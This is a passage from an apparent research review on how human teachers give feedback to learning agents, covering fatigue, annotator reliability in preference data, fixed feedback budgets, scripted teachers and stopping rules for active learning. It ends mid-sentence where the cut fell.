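If teachers stop giving feedback because they are satisfied, they should start again when the learner gets worse. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with university students and a Tetris agent (*How humans teach agents*, 2012).

In one study, 27 students knew that they were training the agent, while 30 others believed they were only criticising a recording. Most of the researchers expected the teachers to give much less feedback once the agent seemed to be playing reasonably well. The critics would have no such reason to cut back, since they did not think their feedback had any effect.

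The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback throughout and trained similar agents. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" in the frequency of feedback by more than four to one. Teachers may still have become satisfied, but believing that they were teaching did not make them reduce their feedback any sooner. Knox and colleagues compared the groups at nine points in the session, but they report no statistical test of whether feedback fell over time. Later papers, including the 2016 one on the museum visitors, cite their work as evidence that feedback does fall.

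Students in this experiment gave feedback so often that the researchers changed the instructions for the next one. Students had been told to press a key if the agent "has made a [good/bad] move". In the next experiment, they were told to press it if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. Students gave feedback less often after the change, even with an almost identical agent. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but a difference in wording could easily distort a comparison of feedback counts between studies.

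The other experiment had 79 students in three groups. The first group trained a normal TAMER agent. The second trained a "reactive" agent, which played worse when its teacher went quiet. It tracked how often the teacher had recently responded, using an average in which each move counted a fifth as much as the next. If a teacher who had responded to every move missed one, this average dropped from 100% to 20%, and the agent became much more likely to choose a poor move. The third group's agent played badly just as much, but in response to the silences of a student in the reactive group rather than those of its own teacher. This control separates the effect of bad play itself from the effect of bad play that follows the teacher's own silence.

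Across all the students, misbehaviour did not significantly change the frequency of feedback, but it made the agents play worse. The normal agents learned to play significantly better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) or the matched agents (p = 0.024).

Knox and colleagues then looked only at the 36 students whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game, because bad play is hard to notice in an agent that always plays badly. In this group, the reactive agent received more feedback than the normal one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

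Even that result may come from how the researchers chose the students. The smaller sample includes 16 of the 19 students with a normal agent but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because the researchers removed students in matched pairs. Anyone who trained a misbehaving agent to play well was probably unusually attentive, and might have given more feedback to any agent.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that feedback returns when a learner gets worse. A stronger test would wait until a teacher had stopped giving feedback, insert a few obvious mistakes at random times, and record whether the teacher responded. This would also disrupt training less than letting the agent play badly throughout. Knox and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why the misbehaving agents learned less. Feedback on bad moves may not help an agent choose between good ones, or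 frustrated teachers may have given worse feedback.

### Why feedback increased in Sophie's Kitchen

Teachers do not always give less feedback as training goes on. When players taught Sophie to bake a cake, the number of rewards they gave per action increased over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall as players got used to the activity. Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session (standard deviation 0.18), and by the third quarter many were giving about one or more. The study had only 18 players, and the researchers did not report a significance test or describe the trend in the final quarter.

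They attribute this to players gradually realising that their feedback worked. Sophie explored almost at random at first, and improvement often became visible only when she started again after a failure. Several players said in interviews that they gave more rewards once they saw that she was learning. This is the opposite of losing hope, so a low rate of rewards at the start of a session may come from doubt.

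The contrast with Tetris probably has several causes. Sophie's players were paid for success and could stop as soon as she baked the cake. The Tetris volunteers could continue long after their agents had stopped improving. A long decline can appear only in sessions that continue past that point, so the two studies may have recorded different parts of the same curve.

### Teachers who lose hope

Sophie's Kitchen also provides some of the best evidence of people giving up on a kind of feedback. Many players attached rewards to objects such as the bowl early on but did so much less by the final quarter, and many said in interviews that these rewards "did not seem to be working". Overall feedback was rising at the time, so a single count of all feedback would have hidden this decline.

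Evidence that people give up on a whole session is more indirect. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites one experiment in which an incompetent robot lowered people's trust in both the robot and their own teaching ability, and another in which a less accurate robot increased people's workload. But these experiments measured opinions, not whether people then gave less feedback.

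Frustration is not a reliable sign that someone is teaching badly. The people who taught Richter and colleagues' puzzle-solving robot were very frustrated, with group averages between 4.28 and 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. The group that taught its robots the most was also the most frustrated. The study did not let people give up, so it is unclear how many would have. Successful teaching dropped after praise, but this is not clear evidence that people tried less, since each success left the robot with fewer concepts to learn.

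### Tiredness in labelling work

People who label data for machine learning do a similar job to teachers, often for much longer. They usually speed up as they go, but the reason is hard to know. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children who taught a robot about parts of the body took a median of 12.6 seconds per round at first and 9.3 seconds in the last five rounds (r = 0.38). The researchers interpret this as the children adapting to their role as teachers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers who judged whether statements were true also spent less time on later statements and made fewer web searches. It suggests fatigue, boredom and learning as explanations, but the study did not measure which was responsible.

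Evidence is mixed on whether people become less accurate when they work faster. People who checked AI-generated suggestions in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Their total time was not correlated with their accuracy (r < 0.04), but when the researchers divided annotation time into quarters, people who took longer were more accurate.

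*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a large fall in agreement among three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, a common sign of inattention.

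Fatigue is only one possible explanation, and the researchers did not ask the students how tired they were. The work took more than two months, and the later batches coincided with deadlines and preparations for the end of the semester. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Such high agreement on ambiguous tweets might mean the students were working side by side and talking, though the researchers say nobody could see the others' labels. If they were talking, part of the fall in agreement came from the students working apart.

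Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that when people compared chatbot answers, quality declined by 0.08 per hour if they simply chose the better answer, 0.06 if they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 if they used sliders to show support and opposition separately. These figures are directly relevant but hard to rely on, because only five people used each method and Du does not explain how he measured "quality" or give any margin of error.

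Repeating questions is a more transparent test, but it needs a baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If questions repeated at the end of a long session also showed 68% agreement, fatigue might not be the cause. The researcher would also need to repeat some questions early in the session, while people were fresh, after a similar delay.

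Some inconsistency also comes from people who have no firm opinion to begin with, and rest would not help with that. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common in data for training language models. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

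In their study of adults with paralysis, Shankar and colleagues came closer to measuring tiredness itself by using a standard questionnaire on mental and physical workload. A complete set of comparisons would have required 153 answers, which would take almost two hours at the participants' average speed. Even with the 30-minute limit, one participant was so tired afterwards that it affected their ratings of the next task. But participants rated each method only once, after finishing it, so the ratings don't show when they became tired or whether their answers got worse.

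Most existing preference data cannot answer these questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that datasets often include timestamps but usually leave out breaks, workload, time on task and what the annotator saw earlier. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and has no data, but it makes a sound statistical argument that if tiredness pushes most annotators' judgments in the same direction, collecting more judgments will not remove the error. Suppose rested annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and tired annotators choose it 70% of the time. If annotators are tired for half of their work, the data will show a 60% preference for longer answers, even if the dataset is ten times as large.

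## Experiments that fix the amount of feedback

When researchers fix the number of queries or the teaching time in advance, teachers cannot make a method look efficient by stopping early, though fatigue can still make their answers worse.

An experiment with a fixed feedback budget does not show whether people would choose to give that much feedback, or when they would stop. Suppose one method produces the better policy after five minutes and another after twenty. The second method will do better in an experiment with twenty-minute sessions, but the first is better for people who would stop after five.

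Outside the laboratory, people may give very little feedback. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that each robot user will supply only a few good-or-bad labels, some of them unreliable. Their method groups users with similar preferences and trains one policy per group from the combined labels. In simulated walking and running tasks, the group policies served users better than a separate policy for each person.

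### Twenty-one minutes with each tool

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave people equal time with two tools. One showed the usual pairs of video clips. The other displayed all the learner's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones close together. The user picked two groups of clips, removed or moved any that did not fit, and chose the better group. The program turned each choice into several preferences, one for each clip in the larger group, so comparing three clips with five produced five preferences.

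Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, once with each tool. The researchers varied the order of the tools and told everyone that the robot's centre should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Each session had seven three-minute rounds of feedback, and the program retrained the robot after each round.

| | Pairs | Interactive groups |
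|---|---|---|
| Feedback time | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Preferences given | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the programmed reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The interactive tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, and the four best policies overall. This evidence is encouraging but weak, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. If the tools were equally good, the interactive one would still do better in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

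The result also depends on fixing time. If the researchers had fixed the number of preferences instead, the average interactive session would have ended after about 11 minutes, and the advantage of interactive sessions might have been smaller or absent.

Participants found the interactive tool more useful but harder to use. One described it as "more cognitively demanding", while another called the pairs "slightly boring and repetitive". People who were free to leave might have quit the interactive tool because it was tiring or the pairs because they were dull. The researchers ended every session after a set time, so their results cannot show which people would have quit sooner.

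### How the unit changes the ranking

Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations that show how a ranking can reverse. A program replaced the user in six tasks and made 400 comparisons with each of three methods. It compared pairs, groups an algorithm suggested, or groups it found by exploring.

| Simulated method | Preferences from 400 comparisons | Position with equal comparisons | Score with equal preferences |
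|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | Third | 0.58 |
| Suggested groups | 1,209 | Second | 0.00 |
| Groups found by exploring | 690 | First | 0.92 |

Suggested groups did better than pairs when both had the same number of comparisons, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). They did significantly worse when both had the same number of preferences (p = 0.035). Their apparent advantage came from producing three times as many preferences, each of which was less useful.

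Neither count measures time. A person needs longer to compare two groups of up to eight clips than to compare two clips, but the simulated user took no time. If a group comparison took three times as long as a pair comparison, a fixed time limit would allow about the same number of preferences with both methods, and pair comparisons would probably do better.

Exploring came first on both measures, but the simulation gave it an advantage because the program chose groups by their true rewards, which a real user can only estimate by watching. The paper's headline figure, a 69.34% improvement over pairs, is probably a difference on the researchers' normalised scale rather than a percentage increase. It equals the sum of the gaps between pairs and suggested groups (41.3) and between suggested groups and exploring (28.04), and percentage increases don't add up in this way.

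*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has a similar problem. Its teacher scores complete attempts from 0 to 10, whereas PEBBLE's teacher compares two short clips. In simulations, scoring did at least as well as PEBBLE, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many labels. But one score usually covered 300 steps of behaviour, while one PEBBLE comparison covered 100, in two clips of 50. The teacher therefore watches as much behaviour for three comparisons as for one score, so scoring reduces viewing time much less than it reduces the number of labels.

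Even when each person's time is fixed, the number of people who contribute to a policy can vary. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who each rated a learner continuously for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two other games. One of its methods converts a person's ratings into comparisons. Ten consecutive ratings, which take five seconds, produce 45 pairs, so the number of comparisons is a poor measure of the person's effort.

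In a treasure-hunting game, this method beat GUIDE, an older method that predicts the ratings directly, when Ji and Chen included only the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE. Time per person was the same in both comparisons, so the ranking depended on which teachers were included.

A voting version, which trained each policy on the combined judgements of reward models from all 50 people, did best with both groups. In the treasure game, each of its policies drew on 500 minutes of feedback, while each policy from the other two methods used ten minutes from one person. Voting may be a good use of existing data, but for someone who needs to train a single policy, this comparison does not hold the amount of feedback equal.

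### Policies after ten questions

Merker and colleagues fixed the number of questions instead of the time. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one part of the task, such as keeping away from a laptop. People then answered ten comparison questions, and the researchers tested how well the robot's learned reward picked out good movements.

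The study tested two improvements. With an "informed prior", the robot kept what it had learned well from the demonstrations and treated the neglected part as unknown, so it focused its questions on that part. The other improvement was an explanation of which part people should pay attention to. Each improvement raised the result after ten questions (p < 0.001), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also reduced people's workload, while the informed prior did not change it.

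The choice of ten questions may have affected the results. In simulations with one neglected part, the versions that combined the informed prior with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The robot gives each part of the task a weight, and the total size of the weights is limited. When every answer concerns the laptop, the laptop's weight grows and the others eventually shrink. The robot learns to avoid the laptop but gets worse at balancing this against keeping the mug upright.

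A teacher who stopped early could therefore end up with a better policy than one who used the whole budget. Readers could see this from results at five, ten and twenty questions, but not from a result at ten alone.

The study also made the task easier than in practice. The researchers told the robot which part the demonstrations had neglected, which it would normally have to work out. They told the participants all four objectives, so everyone taught the same goal. Each participant answered 80 comparisons across the different versions and tasks, but the study does not show how many they would have answered at home. The budget was set in questions, so it excluded the time participants spent reading explanations.

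### Scripted teachers in B-Pref

Most comparisons of preference-learning methods replace people with scripted teachers that follow a known reward function, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times with thousands of labels. Real people make mistakes, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created *B-Pref*, a benchmark that tests methods with several kinds of imperfect scripted teacher.

Their basic model is the formula with which Christiano and colleagues predict people's choices, except that it uses the true rewards and multiplies each clip's total by a number, β, that sets how consistent the teacher is. With β = 1, a teacher chooses a clip that is better by 1 point about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 5 points about 99% of the time. As β grows, the teacher becomes an "oracle" that always chooses the clip with the higher reward. The benchmark has five imperfect teachers:

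| Teacher | How it differs from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the formula above, so most of its errors are on close comparisons |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, on easy and hard comparisons alike |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips earn little reward |
| Equal | Calls two clips equally good when their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

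None of these teachers can end the training. The learning program sends a pair of clips, the teacher answers or skips, and the program sends another pair until it has used up the budget. Skipping is the closest these teachers come to stopping, but a skip applies to only one query. A teacher skips when both clips are poor, whereas a satisfied person stops because the behaviour is good.

The teachers also do not tire, so one with a 10% error rate is as reliable on its 5,000th answer as on its first. The thresholds for skipping and for calling clips equal rise as the policy improves, somewhat as a person might become more demanding, but they never lead to a decision that the policy is good enough.

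### PEBBLE and a newer method

PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel used for their backflip demonstration, was a leading method in 2021 and has since become a standard baseline. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) compared it with a method that starts from a rough reward and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. An engineer might, for example, start by rewarding the robot for moving its hand close to an object.

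In one task, a robot arm had to push a block to a target. A scripted teacher supplied 50 preferences every 5,000 steps in simulation, and the researchers tested the resulting policies on a real arm.

| Training steps | PEBBLE: success on the real arm | Residual reward model: success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |

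If the teacher kept to this schedule, the three rows correspond to 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 labels. The newer method's lead is negligible at the first budget, 20 percentage points at the second and five at the third. A paper that reported only one budget could make the methods look nearly equal or very different. The small gaps are also uncertain. The paper reports 100 attempts per result, but a success rate of 41.6% isn't possible with 100 attempts and would fit 25 successes out of 60.

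The newer method had a clearer advantage in a harder task, in which the arm had to pick up the block and carry it to a target. After 800,000 steps, the newer method succeeded 95% of the time, while PEBBLE never did. However, the label count doesn't include the work of writing the initial reward.

These budgets are also unrealistic for one person. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 6,000 labels would take between 5 and 8.5 hours.

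Cao and colleagues used two of B-Pref's imperfect teachers to test how much errors matter. In a button-pressing task, the version of their method with a hand-written initial reward succeeded 98.8% of the time when the teacher's error rate was 10%, but only 46.0% when it was 15%. If a tired person's error rate rose by a similar amount late in a session, a benchmark with a constant error rate could badly overestimate the final policy's success rate.

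### Scripted labels and human labels

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method with both kinds of teacher. The method, VOTP, starts from a few labelled comparisons, usually ten. It uses a video model to measure how similar the labelled clips are to thousands of unlabelled ones. It then matches the two sets to minimize the total difference between matched clips, and uses the matches to estimate which clip in each unlabelled pair is better.

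The first three results below are scores on which 100 is roughly expert performance, and the other four are percentages of successful attempts.

| Task and data | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
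| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The two walker results account for the whole difference between the averages. Across the other five results, human labels did slightly better (75.6 compared with 75.2). Scripted labels therefore seem a reasonable substitute for human ones in some tasks but not in others, which is not visible in the overall average.

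The table also leaves out a case in which scripted labels worked poorly with every method Luu and colleagues tried, even in large quantities. This case involved another set of Hopper data, for which they therefore used human labels in their main experiments. A scripted teacher that follows the true reward perfectly is thus not always the best teacher.

The comparison provides no evidence about fatigue or stopping, because ten comparisons would take most people a few minutes at most and the researchers chose the number.

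### Which measure of quality should count

A fixed feedback budget makes final quality comparable only if researchers agree on how to measure it. Cao and colleagues also tested their method with five volunteers, who gave 400 preferences for training a simulated robot to open a window. Their method learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate.

The screen showed each clip's total programmed reward to help volunteers with close decisions. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward. Cao and colleagues explain that behaviour can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect. They do not report how often volunteers chose the lower-reward clip across all comparisons. Volunteers might have done so more often without the rewards on screen, since some probably chose the clip with the higher reward when they were unsure.

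If these volunteers dislike clumsy movements, the programmed reward is a poor measure of whether the robot has learned what they want. The success rate also misses this preference, because a robot that opens the window awkwardly still succeeds. A method that learned the volunteers' preferences perfectly could earn less programmed reward than its rival and have the same success rate. To detect its advantage, the researchers would have to show people the final policies and ask which they preferred.

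Programmed reward is a better measure when the researchers have told people what to teach. Kompatscher and colleagues counted preferences that contradicted the programmed reward as mistakes, which was reasonable because they had given participants a precise rule for choosing. The volunteers who taught the window task received only a description of it, so when they disagreed with the reward, they may have been expressing a real preference about how the robot should move.

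### Label savings at matched quality

Some researchers set a target quality and count the labels needed to reach it. Luu and colleagues trained policies with different numbers of labels to see how many it took to match policies trained on the true reward. Without VOTP's automatic labels, it took roughly 50 to 100 labels in the walking and hopping tasks and about 1,000 in the manipulation tasks. With VOTP, it usually took fewer, and in the door task ten labels were enough to do better than training on the true reward.

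Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a large saving of this kind for language models in *RLTHF*. A language model labels all the comparisons, a reward model identifies labels that are probably wrong, and people correct them. On two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human annotation effort.

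The saving in time may be smaller than the saving in labels, because people get the cases that are hardest to judge. If an average label takes 30 seconds and a hard one takes two minutes, labeling the hardest 7% of cases takes 28% of the time needed to label them all. The saving in time would still be large, at 72% instead of 93%.

### A scripted teacher that can stop

To study stopping in simulation, researchers would need a scripted teacher that follows the acceptance, hopelessness and effort conditions in the model of the teacher's decision. Unlike B-Pref's teachers, it would have to judge the policy only from the attempts it has watched, and remember past progress. Each answer would use up some of its effort, and it would make more mistakes as its remaining effort ran low.

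Some of these parts already exist. Huang and colleagues studied robot gaze using modelled teachers, which estimated how much a learner knew from the examples they had given it. Liu and colleagues used a scripted teacher that scores a smaller share of attempts as the policy improves. It scores five of every ten attempts at first, then ten of every hundred once the learner reaches about a quarter of the maximum reward. But the schedule for this change depends on the measured reward, and the teacher continues at the lower rate until the researchers end the training. In a small test with real users, Liu and colleagues let the users decide when to switch to the lower rate.

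A simple stopping rule can end training too early. Suppose a teacher watches five attempts at a time and stops as soon as all five succeed. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time has a 17% chance of passing one check. If the teacher checks ten times and the robot does not improve, it has an 84% chance of passing at least once. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 27% chance of passing at least once in ten checks. A teacher who checks often will therefore accept many unfinished policies, even if they judge every attempt correctly.

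In a simulation, researchers could let the learner continue after the scripted teacher stops, and measure how much quality was lost by stopping early. They could also compare the ranking of methods at the stopping points with the ranking at a fixed budget. Before doing either, they would need to check that the scripted teacher stops when people do. The dish-stacking experiment by Habibian and colleagues is a good test, because people answered about twice as many questions with one method as with the other. A useful scripted teacher should reproduce the results for both methods with the same settings, and then predict when people stop in a task the researchers did not use to choose those settings.

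## Stopping rules that do not rely on the teacher's impression

A study can have a computer, instead of the teacher, decide when to stop by applying the same rule to every session. The rule might compare the value of another answer with the effort it takes, estimate the policy's quality, check whether the policy is still changing, or test it directly. Teachers can still leave before the rule ends their session, but researchers can then treat the session as censored instead of counting it as a quick success.

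### Stopping when no question is worth its cost

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a stopping rule for a robot that learns from comparisons. The program gives a probability to each reward function the person might have, and updates these probabilities after every answer. A question's value is the amount of information its answer should provide about the reward function:

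value = H(q) − average of H(q | ω)

Here q is the answer, ω is the reward function, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(q) is high when the program cannot predict the answer. People answer inconsistently when two clips look alike, so some uncertainty would remain even if the program knew what the person wanted. The formula subtracts this remaining uncertainty.

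The program then subtracts each question's cost from its value and asks the question with the highest result. It stops when the highest result is below zero.

Suppose a robot needs to learn whether its owner prefers careful or fast dishwasher loading, and both are equally likely at first. Each question shows one clip of careful loading and one of fast loading, and the owner chooses the clip that matches their preference 90% of the time.

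| Answers so far | Probability of the likelier preference | Value of the next question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| One | 90% | 0.21 bits |
| Two that agree | 98.8% | 0.03 bits |

If the robot asks only questions that it expects to yield more than 0.1 bits of information, it stops after two answers that agree. If they disagree, the probability returns to 50% and the robot keeps asking. With a threshold of 0.25 bits it would stop after one answer, and with 0.02 bits it would need three that agree.

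The cost therefore determines the feedback count, but there is no obvious way to convert a minute of someone's time into bits. Bıyık and colleagues chose the cost by simulating 100 users and finding where learning levelled off. They then tested the rule on 100 other simulated users in each of four tasks. The total information gained, minus the cost, was close to the best possible, but this difference does not measure the quality of the final policy. The real participants answered a fixed 30 questions, half from each of two methods, so the study did not test the stopping rule with people.

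Bıyık and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal, but the proof only compares stopping with lists of further questions fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can sometimes do better. In the dishwasher example, with a penalty of 0.25 bits per question, the robot stops after one answer because the next question is worth only 0.21 bits. But there is an 18% chance that the next answer would contradict the first, which would make another question worth 0.53 bits. With that possibility included, continuing is worth only about 0.01 bits more than stopping.

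Assuming the wrong error rate for the teacher can do more harm. With a cost of 0.1 bits, the robot stops when one preference is two answers ahead. If the owner makes errors at the assumed rate of 10%, the robot is wrong 1.2% of the time. If the owner is tired and makes errors 30% of the time, the robot is wrong about 16% of the time but still estimates its chance of being wrong at 1.2%.

Newer methods do not always include such a rule. The main algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) chooses its questions carefully but stops after a set number. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a stopping rule in its theoretical analysis, but also presents an algorithm that runs until its labelling budget is used up.

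### A high-confidence limit on regret

A robot can be uncertain about a person's exact preferences and still know enough to act well. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore base their stopping rule on the policy's regret. They put regret on a scale where 0 is as good as the best policy and 1 is as bad as acting at random:

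regret = (value of best policy − value of robot's policy) / (value of best policy − value of random policy)

The robot cannot calculate its true regret because it does not know the person's reward function. After each demonstration, the program instead does the following:

1. It samples many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, with more probable ones appearing more often.
2. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward function.
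3. It calculates how much regret this policy would have under each sampled reward function.
4. It sorts these values and takes one near the top as an upper bound. With 100 samples and the researchers' usual settings, this is the 99th value from the bottom. The 95th would be a direct estimate of the level that regret stays below with 95% probability, and the higher value allows for sampling error.
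5. It stops if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 0.3.

Trinh and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments, including a grid, a driving task and a moon landing. They scored each rule with F1, which falls when a rule stops too soon or fails to stop when the policy is good enough. In the grid and driving tasks, their rule scored close to the maximum of 1 at every threshold. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that stopped when the policy matched every held-out demonstration. Across all the tasks, the two rules' F1 scores did not differ significantly.

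The rule rarely stopped training too soon when the demonstrations were good. Its false positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of demonstrations were suboptimal, and then rose. The number of demonstrations hardly changed as their quality fell, so the program did not compensate for a poor teacher by requesting more.

Eleven people then taught the grid and driving tasks. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule ended teaching after they had demonstrated actions in 22% and 25% of the possible situations, compared with 45% to 69% under two simpler rules. The teachers rated the final policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, slightly but not significantly higher than with the other rules. The results for people do not include the policies' regret, so they do not show how often the rule stopped real teachers too soon.

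Earlier mathematical guarantees made fewer assumptions about the teacher but were impractical. One of them would have required about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a regret of 0.1 in the grid tasks, whereas Trinh and colleagues found that their bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations in a simple grid.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar criterion to choose what the teacher should demonstrate next. They look for situations where a demonstration would reveal most about the policy's mistakes, and prove an upper limit on the average number of demonstrations needed to make low regret sufficiently probable. On random grids with 100 squares, a version of their method met the criterion within 50 single-action demonstrations. With four possible moves, their limit for a grid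 of that size is more than 20 billion. The proof shows that teaching will eventually be sufficient, but the limit is too high to help plan a session. Their experiments ran to a fixed budget instead of stopping when the method met the criterion.

### When the reward model is wrong

These rules depend on a list of features that the reward function might use. Bıyık et al. and Trinh et al. also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Suppose the owner of the dishwasher robot cares most about chipped plates, but none of the features measures how hard the robot grips them. No sampled reward function will account for chipping, so the bound on regret can fall almost to zero while the robot chips every plate. More samples will not help, because the true reward function is not among the possibilities. A rule based on information value can fail in the same way, stopping once the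 robot knows the owner's other preferences.

The owner's answers might instead look inconsistent, which could keep the program uncertain and prolong teaching. The error can therefore make teaching too short or too long, and the program's reported confidence does not reveal it.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which the true preferences did not follow a weighted sum. A weighted-sum model stopped improving while it still mispredicted more than 10% of preferences. A more flexible model kept improving when questions were chosen the same way. Once the weighted-sum model's weights are well known, further questions would provide little information about them, so a stopping rule based on information value could end the questioning despite the errors.

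Both rules also require an estimate of the teacher's reliability. Trinh and colleagues suggest making this estimate in a calibration stage before teaching, but that would not detect a later drop in reliability during the session. Bajgar and colleagues also assume that the program has an exact model of how the environment responds to each action, which is reasonable for a small grid but not for most kitchens.

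### Stopping when successive models agree

Researchers who train programs to classify text often use active learning, in which the program chooses the examples that people label. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, stop when new labels no longer change the program's predictions. After each batch of labels, they compare the newest model with the previous one on 2,000 examples that nobody has to label, using this measure of agreement:

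kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Labelling ends when the average kappa over the last three comparisons reaches 0.99. This is stricter than 99% agreement. If two spam filters each mark 10% of emails as spam, they would agree on 82% by chance, so they must agree on 99.82% to score 0.99.

Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker compared several rules on eleven sets of text data. Quality here is an F1 score for the classifier, multiplied by 100.

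| Rule | Average labels | Average quality | Largest loss compared with using every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive models agree | 2,152 | 81.7 | 82.4 instead of 84.3 (names of DNA) |
| Model's confidence levels off | 2,301 | 78.5 | 76.5 instead of 90.3 (names of proteins) |
| Model's confidence keeps falling | 21,294 | 62.3 | 30.3 instead of 80.2 (course web pages) |
| Use every label | 28,509 | 81.3 | None |

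The agreement rule used less than 8% of the labels with almost no loss of quality on average. The rule based on falling confidence stopped far too soon on web pages and news articles. On one set of emails, however, it used all 56,000 labels, while the agreement rule reached nearly the same quality with 2,100.

A human teacher who chooses what to demonstrate might show the robot the same easy plates several times. The policy would stop changing because the demonstrations added no new information, and an agreement rule would end the session. Trinh and colleagues tried such a rule, which stopped when the policy had not changed for a set number of demonstrations, and found it significantly less accurate than their bound on regret.

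Policies can also be less stable than text classifiers. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) points out that a reinforcement learner's performance can go up and down as it explores, so its performance may never settle enough to trigger such a rule.

A stable result can also be well short of its target. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, includes a backup rule that ends testing when more data barely improves the precision of the estimate. In a check with deliberately loose settings, this rule ended all nine simulated tests and was about equally efficient whether the precision target was 0.05 or 0.005. It stopped the tests because of diminishing returns, regardless of the target.

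### Testing a random sample

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. A program learns from their decisions and suggests what to read next. They want to stop once they have found, say, 80% of the relevant documents. This percentage is called recall, and they can estimate it by drawing a random sample at the start, having separate reviewers identify the relevant documents in it, and tracking what share of these the main review has found.

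*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that if the main review aims for 80% recall and stops as soon as it has found 80% of the relevant documents in a sample, it stops too soon on average. In the paper's simplest example, every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. With a sample of ten from a large collection, the review stops when it finds the fifth sample document. Its average recall is about 45%, and it has a 62% chance of ending below the target.

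Their correction is to calculate, before the review starts, how many sample documents the reviewers must find. For a sample of r relevant documents and a target recall of t, they choose the smallest number j for which

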